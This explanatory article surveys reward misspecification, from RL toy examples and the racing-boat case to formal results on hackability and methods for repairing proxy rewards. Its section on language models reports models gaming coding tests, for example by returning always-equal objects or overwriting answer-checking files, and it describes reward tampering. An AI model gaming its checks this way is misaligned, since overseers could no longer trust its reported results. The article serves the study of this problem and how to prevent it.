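# Reward misspecification: when the specified objective diverges from the intended one

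## What reward misspecification means and where the idea came from

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the objective people train an AI system on and the objective they intended. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical score, called the reward. People have to define the reward or build something that produces it, and it can favour behaviour they never wanted. In one racing game, a boat could earn more points by going in circles than by finishing the race, so a system trained on the points went in circles, and more training would not have fixed this.

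### The reward and what it stands in for

At each step, a reinforcement learning system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the action, and the *reward function* is the rule that produces the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, the total reward the policy is expected to collect. Most designers make a reward count for less the later it arrives. They pick a discount factor γ slightly below 1, and the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

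In a few domains, the designer can write down exactly what matters. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes on decision theory for machines, uses the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for everything else. The player cares about the queen only as a means of winning, so keeping it needs no separate reward. No such formula exists for a tidy office or a helpful answer. In these cases, designers train on a *proxy reward*, which they can measure, in place of the *true reward*, the function that would capture what they intend. They often know the true reward only in part, and may recognise a bad outcome without being able to state the rule that makes it bad.

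### A loose sense and a strict one

Loosely, a reward is misspecified if the proxy reward differs from the true reward anywhere. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey centred on language models, write this difference as Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where x is the prompt or situation, y the system's output, r* the true reward and r̃ the proxy. They use "misspecification" more strictly, for a proxy that fails to preserve the true reward's preference ordering. This means that for some pair of outputs, A and B, the true reward puts A above B and the proxy does not. When a system acts over many steps, the ordering ranks whole policies by their return.

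The strict sense is more useful because many numerical differences between reward functions don't change how policies rank. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, multiplies every return by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. Van Roy adds that shifting all rewards by a constant doesn't change preferences between policies either. That holds in Van Roy's setting, where the process continues indefinitely and policies are compared by average reward. It can fail when a policy can end an episode early, because a constant bonus per step then favors policies that prolong the episode.

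### A pit worth +5 and a pit worth +20

The smallest worked example comes from a classroom tool. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a five-by-five grid with a start in one corner and a goal in the opposite one. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, every other step earns a reward of −0.1, and entering either of two pits ends the episode with a reward of −10. The goal is eight steps from the start, and the nearest pit is four. The grid is small enough for a computer to calculate the best policy exactly, and Jueng compares that policy with the one found by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm.

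Suppose a student now changes the pit's reward to R. With γ = 0.95, the walk to the goal has a return of 6.38, from seven small penalties followed by a discounted 10. The walk to the pit has three small penalties followed by R, for a return of −0.285 + 0.857R. The pit walk has the higher return once R exceeds 7.774.

At R = 20, the pit is worth 16.86, far more than the goal. The optimal policy goes straight to the pit, and Q-learning found the same route in all ten runs. The reward is misspecified because the student wanted the agent to reach the goal but wrote a reward that the agent maximizes by going to the pit.

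At R = 5 the agent again ended in a pit in all ten runs, although this time the pit is worth only about 4.0 and the optimal policy is still to walk to the goal. The agent didn't learn that policy because the pit lies closer to the start and ends the episode, so it seldom reached the goal and the goal's higher value rarely fed back into its estimates. Jueng calls this an exploration failure and admits to first misreading it as reward hacking.

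Two agents can show the same unwanted behavior for different reasons. If a perfect optimizer of the written reward would also behave that way, the fault lies in the reward. Otherwise, something went wrong in the learning.

A "no" does not show that the reward is well specified, though. Under the original rewards, bumping into a wall forever has a return of −2 and walking into the pit about −8.9. Changing the pit's reward to +5 reverses the order of these two poor behaviours, so the +5 reward is also misspecified in the strict ranking sense, even though its best policy is the right one. It also contributed to the failure, since the same algorithm learned to reach the goal when the pit had a reward of −10. The question about the perfect optimizer concerns only the best policy, and an imperfect learner can get stuck on a worse one.

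Even adding the same constant to every reward can make wandering the grid worth more than reaching the goal. If we add 1 to each reward in the original version, walking to the goal is worth about 13.1 and wandering forever is worth 18.

### From Midas to the standard model

Writers on AI usually illustrate the problem with King Midas. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Bacchus lets the king choose a reward for returning an old companion. Midas answers, in Brookes More's 1922 translation, "Cause whatsoever I shall touch to change at once to yellow gold." Bread then stiffens in his hand and wine turns to liquid gold in his mouth. Bacchus has granted exactly what Midas asked for, so by the test above the fault is in the wish. Midas is lucky that the god takes the gift back when he begs.

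Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people cannot step in before the action is complete. With such machines, he wrote in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), "the purpose put into the machine" had better be the one "which we really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

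Another of Wiener's examples is closer to present-day practice. He observed that nobody can train a machine for nuclear war on real wars, so its makers would have to train it on a war game. The game's rules for victory would then act as a proxy reward. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the country's survival.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, extended the warning into a criticism of his whole field. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, quotes him on "the old King Midas problem". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes what he calls the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. Reinforcement learning is one example, and control theorists who minimize a cost function and statisticians who minimize a loss work the same way. He argues that the standard model,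 "despite all its achievements, is a mistake", because people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a Go board.

Russell (2014) described the mechanism in an earlier essay, *Of myths and moonshine*. An objective may depend on only some of the variables that a system controls, and the optimizer will then often set the others to extreme values. The objective doesn't penalize those values, so if changing an unscored variable raises the score even slightly, the optimizer has an incentive to change it as far as it can. When people care about that variable, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

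"Often" is the right word because the argument holds only when the neglected variables trade off against the scored ones. Russell also grants that the standard model works when people can state the relevant objectives in full. How common such cases are is an open question, and his own proposal, a machine that stays uncertain about what people want, is based on the view that they are rare.

### Sorting accidents by their cause

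Much of the early discussion was about superintelligence. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought this focus made the discussion needlessly speculative and asked instead how ordinary machine learning systems go wrong. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had one task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results, and they classified accidents by where in the process the problem began. Their examples used a fictional office-cleaning robot.

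The designer may have written the wrong objective function, so that maximizing it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". This restates the perfect-optimizer test. Two of the paper's five problems belong here. *Negative side effects* occur when the objective leaves out most of the environment. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its path if that saves time. *Reward hacking* occurs when the objective has an easy loophole. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision.

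*Scalable oversight* is a different problem, in which the designer can evaluate the right objective but doing so often is impractical. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost something, so it has to extrapolate from few answers.

The two remaining problems arise during learning, even though the formal objective is correct. *Safe exploration* concerns cases like a robot that experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Robustness to distributional shift* concerns cases like a robot that learned in an office and works dangerously on a factory floor. Jueng's agent with the +5 pit is closest to this group, because it explored poorly and would have done better with more exploration.

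DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) then built the distinction into a test suite of small grid environments. Each environment has a reward that the agent receives and a performance function that is hidden from the agent. An environment poses a specification problem if the two differ, and a robustness problem if they agree and the difficulty lies elsewhere.

A year later a DeepMind group widened this into three fields. Specification means defining what the system is for, robustness means keeping it safe under disturbances and unfamiliar conditions, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it while it runs. The group distinguished three levels of specification, which Rudner and Toner (2021) explain for policymakers in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical description that perfectly matches the designer's wishes. The *design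 specification* is the objective that the designer builds in. The *revealed specification* is the objective that can be inferred from the system's behaviour.

The racing boat fits the scheme well. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives a first-hand account of training it to play the game CoastRunners. The ideal specification was to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. The design specification was the game's score, which gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The team had assumed that the score would reflect how well the boat raced. The trained boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

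The gap in this case is between the ideal and design specifications. The design and revealed specifications hardly differ, because circling did earn more than anyone could earn by completing the course normally. OpenAI did not compute the optimal policy, as Jueng could for 25 cells, and did not need to, because even a perfect optimizer will not choose the wanted behaviour once an unwanted one outscores it.

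*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to bad reward shaping. Shaping means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. It is safe if it is "potential-based", meaning roughly that the agent loses the reward for reaching a good position when it leaves, so going in a loop gains it nothing. But the boat was rewarded for hitting the targets again on every lap. OpenAI's account suggests a simpler error, because the boat got no reward for finishing the race, so the targets had nothing to supplement. The team had used the game's own score, which its makers designed for human players, who wanted to race anyway.

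In DeepMind's scheme, a difference between the ideal and design specifications is a design problem, and a difference between the design and revealed specifications is an emergent problem. Reward misspecification is a design problem, and some researchers equate it with "outer misalignment". Because the scheme counts both kinds as specification problems, one can occur even when the reward function is correct, for instance when an agent interferes with the machinery that delivers the reward.

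Some design problems are harder to spot than a burning boat. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Its developers wanted it to rate strong candidates highly, but they trained it on the résumés of people the company had already hired, so it learned to favour applicants who resembled them. It marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". There was no obvious malfunction, and the engineers took several months to discover the problem. The tool didn't use reinforcement learning, but it had the same gap between ideal and design.

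### Neighbouring terms

Misspecification is a property of a reward, judged against the true reward, and it exists before any training. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true one. In Van Roy's version of the Midas story, a genie grants the king's wish. The king's inaccurate wish is the misspecification, and the genie's literal optimization of it produces the hacking. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" more narrowly, only for clever loopholes, so they count the broken vase as a separate problem.

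Krakovna and colleagues use the term *specification gaming* for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It is close to reward hacking, but they count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward. The term therefore also covers a simulated walker that exploited faulty physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

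In *reward tampering*, the agent changes whatever stores or produces the reward. It might overwrite a number on the computer it runs on, or nudge its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The reward function may have been correct before the agent tampered with it.

*Goodhart's law* is older than this work and comes from economics. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The law describes what pressure does to a measure, but a reward can be misspecified without any pressure on it, and a weak learner may never find the flaw. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm can turn even a slight misspecification into an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. Alexander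 Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt later tested this effect experimentally.

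## When a misspecified reward leads to bad behaviour

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiment on this question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Earlier researchers had mostly collected striking cases, such as the racing boat, or studied small grid worlds. Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote flawed rewards, trained policies of different ability on each one, and scored every policy with the true reward.

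### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

In the traffic simulation, the policy controls a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID simulation, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The other two tasks are flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

The nine proxies were misspecified in three ways. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights. For example, a traffic reward may count both commute time and acceleration but penalize acceleration too little. An *ontological* misspecification uses a different quantity for the same concept, such as average speed in place of commute time. A *scope* misspecification measures too small an area or too short a period. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push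 congestion onto local streets.

The researchers varied the number of parameters in the policy's networks by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. This happened with one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological proxies and the only scope proxy, but there are too few cases to rank the three kinds by danger. In four of the five, the true reward fell suddenly and the policy began to behave in a different way, which the researchers call a phase transition.

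Model size is only one source of ability, so the experiments also varied training time, the precision of actions and the quality of observations, each in one environment. Longer training on Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More COVID testing, which improved the observations, had the same effect. A policy that got better at exploiting a flaw should have gained proxy reward, so exploitation alone does not explain the last two results.

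Some misspecified rewards did no harm. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose.

### Faster traffic and longer commutes

The highway merge was one of the tasks in which behaviour changed suddenly as networks got larger. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. Smaller networks let the autonomous car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp so the others didn't have to slow down.

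An example with invented numbers shows why this earns more reward. Suppose ten cars must travel 1,000 metres. If all of them merge and drive at 17 m/s, each takes about 59 seconds. If one stands still on the ramp, the other nine can drive at 20 m/s and take 50 seconds each. The mean speed rises from 17 to 18 m/s, because (9 × 20 + 0) / 10 = 18. But if the stopped car has lost 300 seconds when we stop counting, the mean time has risen from about 59 to at least (9 × 50 + 300) / 10 = 75 seconds. The stopped car lowers the mean speed by at most a tenth, however long it waits, but the mean time keeps rising as it waits.

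In the COVID simulation, the proxy left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, but a real government might face unrest if it acted with so few visible infections.

Pan and colleagues tested whether these proxies were simply bad ones by measuring the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy. The correlation was mostly positive, but the true reward still fell. The only negative correlation was in the merge with average speed as its proxy.

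Sudden shifts make it hard to extrapolate from smaller models. The researchers therefore tested whether a detector could recognize a bad policy without seeing the true reward. Each detector compared the policy's actions with those of a trusted policy in the same situations. The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. All three baseline detectors exceeded 88% on one task and fell below 60% on another. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, and a single author had labelled them.

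The simulations were small and the researchers built the proxies by hand, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The five also include the glucose task, where Pan and colleagues describe the patient's expected costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, because a poorer patient may want the cheapest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counted as a failure even though the patient was safer, because the extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than the emergency visits it prevented, at $1,350 each.

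Their own summary table gives the objective as minimizing health risk. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reverse the roles, with health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also use cost as the proxy. Which version is right depends on whether the designer wants to protect the patient's health or budget, and nothing in the simulator can settle that. The same policy can therefore count as a failure or a success, depending on the designer's aim.

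### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

Could a careful designer write a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimization? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied this mathematically. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

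where J is the return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. This is narrower than strict misspecification, because a proxy that merely ties two policies doesn't make the pair hackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room, or [1, 1, 1]. If the designer forgets the kitchen and writes the proxy reward [1, 1, 0], the proxy is still safe. Any change that raises the proxy return adds at least one scored room and loses at most the kitchen, so the true return cannot fall. With [1, 0, 0], the robot can gain a proxy point by switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, which lowers the true return from 2 to 1.

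The first proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot could randomize, cleaning only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise would have a higher proxy return than always cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 against 0), but a lower true return (0.5 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy's return can be written as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

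where F(s, a) counts how often the policy takes action a in situation s, with later visits discounted. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The return is linear in those counts, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which the return rises steadily. Randomizing allows tiny changes in the counts, so the points for all stochastic policies fill a solid region. If the proxy's direction differs at all from the true reward's, a small step from inside the region can go forward along one and backward along the other.

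The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, since they also fill a solid region. With a finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight ways to choose rooms, other unhackable pairs always exist.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls its definition of hackability "arguably too strict" and notes that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the only case where they rank policies in opposite orders involves a policy that no learner would find. For example, a dishwashing robot could score badly on dishes and well on human values by solving climate change, but nobody expects it to find a way to do that.

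The definition also doesn't measure how much harm a reversal does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a slight error in the reward can lead to the worst possible outcome. Its example has a waiting state with reward 0, a middle state with reward −1 and a goal with a large reward, after which the agent must wait again. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. One round trip then takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If a designer tries to reward progress by giving the middle state +1 instead of −1, the round trip earns about 0.21 per step under this proxy, but staying in the middle state forever earns 1. The agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

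The example works because the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay in the unpleasant middle state indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect the same pattern in more complex environments but have not proved a general theorem.

### Judging a proxy against ordinary behaviour

If nearly every proxy is hackable, calling a proxy hackable does not help a designer choose between them. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore start from how people choose a proxy. A traffic engineer who picks average speed is thinking of normal driving, where higher speeds go with shorter commutes. They formalize normal behaviour as a *base policy*. A proxy is reasonable if its correlation r with the true reward is above 0 over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy ends up with a lower true return than the base policy.

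Under this definition, the negative of the true reward is a bad reward function but not a hacked proxy, because it was never positively correlated with the true reward. A mediocre policy doesn't count as reward hacking if it beats the base policy. The definition also explains why the merge proxy can look good beforehand. Average speed tracks commute time when cars drive like people, who rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely.

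This suggests penalizing a policy for leaving the situations that the base policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward. The term χ² measures how far the two policies' visits differ. It is 1 if the new policy confines itself to half of what the base policy does, and 4 if it confines itself to a fifth. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.5 in the first case. In the second it is −0.25, so the policy may have got worse. If the policy does anything the base policy never does, there is no guarantee at all.

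Developers already use a related penalty, usually KL divergence, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model, a network that predicts human judgments. KL divergence compares the policies' probabilities for individual actions, so it can miss slow drift. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step could still push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, ORPO, compares how often the policies visit each state, which it estimates with a second network.

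The table gives median true returns over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
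| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | none |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy in all five tasks, and the penalty on visits fixed this in each one. But the penalty sometimes recovered little of the possible improvement. In the pandemic task, a policy trained on the true reward did far better, presumably because a good pandemic policy looks unlike the base policy. The RLHF row has an empty cell because the "true" reward there was a larger reward model, which the researchers found could also be hacked with enough optimization.

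Liu and colleagues object that ORPO's designers chose the penalty strength using the true reward, which nobody has in practice. They also found that the second network had not been trained enough, so some policies still reached situations the base policy rarely or never visits. Their method maximizes the worst-case return over all reward functions that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting penalty resembles ORPO's, but it subtracts the square of the proxy gain from χ², which gives a tighter bound. In the example above, the guaranteed gain in the first case rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

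Their policies were trained for the worst case, so it is not very surprising that they had better worst-case returns than ORPO's. They also remained competitive on the true reward. A designer still has to guess r and supply a base policy worth staying close to.

### Do more capable language models hack more?

Pan and colleagues' networks were tiny by current standards. The closest recent equivalent is an experiment by Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained language models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes. One exploit was to return an object that counts as equal to anything. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. The hacking rate reached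 about 0.65 by the end of training. They also observed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the flawed tests and how to satisfy them.

Beigi and colleagues had some success in predicting reward hacking early. During training, they repeatedly asked the model whether a given program solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might exploit them. The model's answers improved before hacking became common and predicted how severe the hacking would be.

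Other training experiments show no simple effect of size. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models arithmetic puzzles along with write access to the file that checked the answers. Only two learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The researchers then trained models on example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated, before applying reinforcement learning. Afterwards, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated more than 96% of the time, while Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, almost never did. They conclude that size, architecture and training data together affect whether a model learns to cheat.

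In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned DeepMind's safety gridworlds into text and trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. Training widened the gap between visible and hidden reward, even in the larger models. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration: the models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine immediately, then stopped searching for safer ones. As with Jueng's agent and the +5 pit, a flawed reward and a learning failure can both contribute to bad behaviour.

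Tests of finished models give conflicting evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks. But newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The wording of the instructions could matter more than the choice of model. On another set of tasks, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

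Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents visible tests of single features and held back tests that combined those features. Every model did well on the visible tests, and the stronger ones' scores dropped less on the hidden tests, though none closed the gap entirely. However, the gap also includes honest failures, because a weak model that can't make its features work together will score badly on the hidden tests without having tried to exploit anything.

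Comparisons between different models also cannot isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in other ways. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 leading models. Of two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training, the one mainly fine-tuned on examples had a rate of 0.6% and the one trained by reinforcement learning had a rate of 13.9%, a difference that size cannot explain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of model evaluations, therefore does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons. Many of these tests also plant the loophole. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the key uncertainty is whether models would behave this way under natural conditions.

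Most plausibly, capability determines which flaws a model can exploit, and training strongly affects whether it does. Pan and colleagues varied model size but kept the training setup fixed, so they saw almost only the effect of capability. Developers of commercial models change size and training at once, and a low rate of exploits may partly reflect easy tasks. In Thaman's study, models with almost no exploits on standard tasks produced more on harder versions. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found less hacking among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder problems.

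## Recovering the intended objective from flawed evidence

Designers rarely know the true reward in full, but they have evidence about it, such as the reward they wrote or the choices people make. An algorithm can learn from this evidence only if it assumes something about how the evidence was produced. The main methods make different assumptions, and each can fail when its assumption is wrong.

### Reading a written reward in context

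In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that the designer probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the particular training environment they had in mind. The written reward is therefore strong evidence of what the designer wants in the situations they considered, but weak evidence of what they want in others.

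Let r̃ be the written reward, r* a candidate for the true one, and M the training environment. Bayes' rule gives

P(r* | r̃, M) ∝ P(r̃ | r*, M) × P(r*).

In words, a candidate is probable if it was plausible to begin with and if a designer who wanted it would probably have written r̃. For the second condition, the method uses

P(r̃ | r*, M) ∝ exp(β × J),

where J is the return, measured by r*, of a robot that follows r̃ in M. A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill.

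The paper's main example is a robot that encounters lava, which its designer hadn't considered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step has a reward of −1 and the written reward gives lava a weight of 0. The training map had no lava, so a weight of −10 would have produced the same training behaviour. If the two weights were equally plausible beforehand, they still are. The robot must choose between a 5-step path across one lava square and an 8-step detour.

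| How the robot treats the lava weight | Lava path | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the written 0 literally | −5 | −8 | Lava path |
| Averages over 0 and −10 | −10 | −8 | Detour |
| Assumes the worst case | −15 | −8 | Detour |

The inference would change if the training map had offered the same two paths. A designer who wanted −10 but wrote 0 would have got a true return of −15 instead of the −8 they would have got by writing −10. If those were the only two weights the designer could have written and β were 1, the chance of this mistake would be about 1 in 1,100. The probability that lava is bad would drop from a half to about 0.1%, and the robot could reasonably cross.

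Averaging leads to the detour only because the possible weights for lava are one-sided. If lava could equally be worth +10 or −10, the average is 0 and the robot drives in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning on the average ignores this uncertainty, so their robot plans for the worst case. The drawback is that it also avoids pleasant surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold.

In small grid worlds, a robot that treated the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted avoided lava far better than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava sensor and only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier for the familiar terrains, which could mistake lava for the target. The designers were simulated, and every reward was a simple weighted sum.

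The method also depends on the training behaviour being roughly what the designer intended. OpenAI's racing boat went in circles during training, so applying the method literally would mean treating the circling as evidence that its designers wanted circles.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer answers a series of questions comparing different reward functions, and the algorithm chooses the questions to be as informative as possible. This approach did substantially better than the original method in new environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and treats each one as separate evidence about the intended objective.

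In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) add a learned correction g to the written reward r̃, without assuming that r̃ worked in training. In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the current repaired reward, r̃ + g, and people compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. Training keeps the correction close to zero where the written reward already agrees with people's choices. When the two disagree, training tends to lower the score of the rejected behaviour and leave the score of the preferred one alone, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high.

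They tested this on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues also used. In all four, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, even with a random reference policy. However, a program generated the preferences from the true reward, and each result averages only three training runs. In the glucose task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the repaired reward was still a proxy.

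### Gaps in contracts and gaps in rewards

People face a similar problem when they hire workers. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to such a contract and explains why real contracts are incomplete. Nobody can foresee every contingency, and writing terms for unlikely ones may cost more than it is worth. Some things matter to the parties, but no court could verify them. The parties may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

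Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification, like such gaps, is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Contracts between people work despite missing terms because law and custom supply them. A removal worker who is paid by the box walks around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking the vase could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot with the same reward knocks the vase over because its reward includes none of these consequences.

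The analogy between a human worker and a machine fails in two ways. A human worker has their own goals and needs an incentive to serve the employer. A machine gets its goals from its designers, so their goals need not conflict until the machine pursues a reward that differs from what the designers want. The penalties that deter human workers from misbehaving are also hard to apply to a machine, because it has no wages to lose.

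Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose machines that predict which actions a community would condemn and lower the reward for those actions. A fixed rule against breaking vases would not be enough for a robot carrying boxes, because the boxes might hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients.

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the contract analogy to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible answer to every prompt. Language models probably make part of the 2018 proposal easier, because their training text contains a great deal about what people object to. But a model that can predict an objection may still disregard it if the training reward doesn't account for it.

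Contract theory also suggests that a stronger incentive can be worse. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, they may neglect to teach creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, the designers of a self-driving car may need to weaken its reward for speed if they can't reliably reward it for being considerate to other drivers.

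Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how bad this kind of neglect can get. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, and the robot optimizes a fixed proxy as far as it can. The true value eventually falls below any given level if two further conditions hold. First, moving too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. This proves Russell's warning about unscored variables, but only for worlds that meet these conditions.

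Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system raises these two, the others fall, and when all four reach 5 the total is 20, the highest possible. But the proxy can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0, for a total of 14.1, which is less than at the start. The loss stops there in this example, but the theorem also covers worlds in which a neglected attribute can keep falling.

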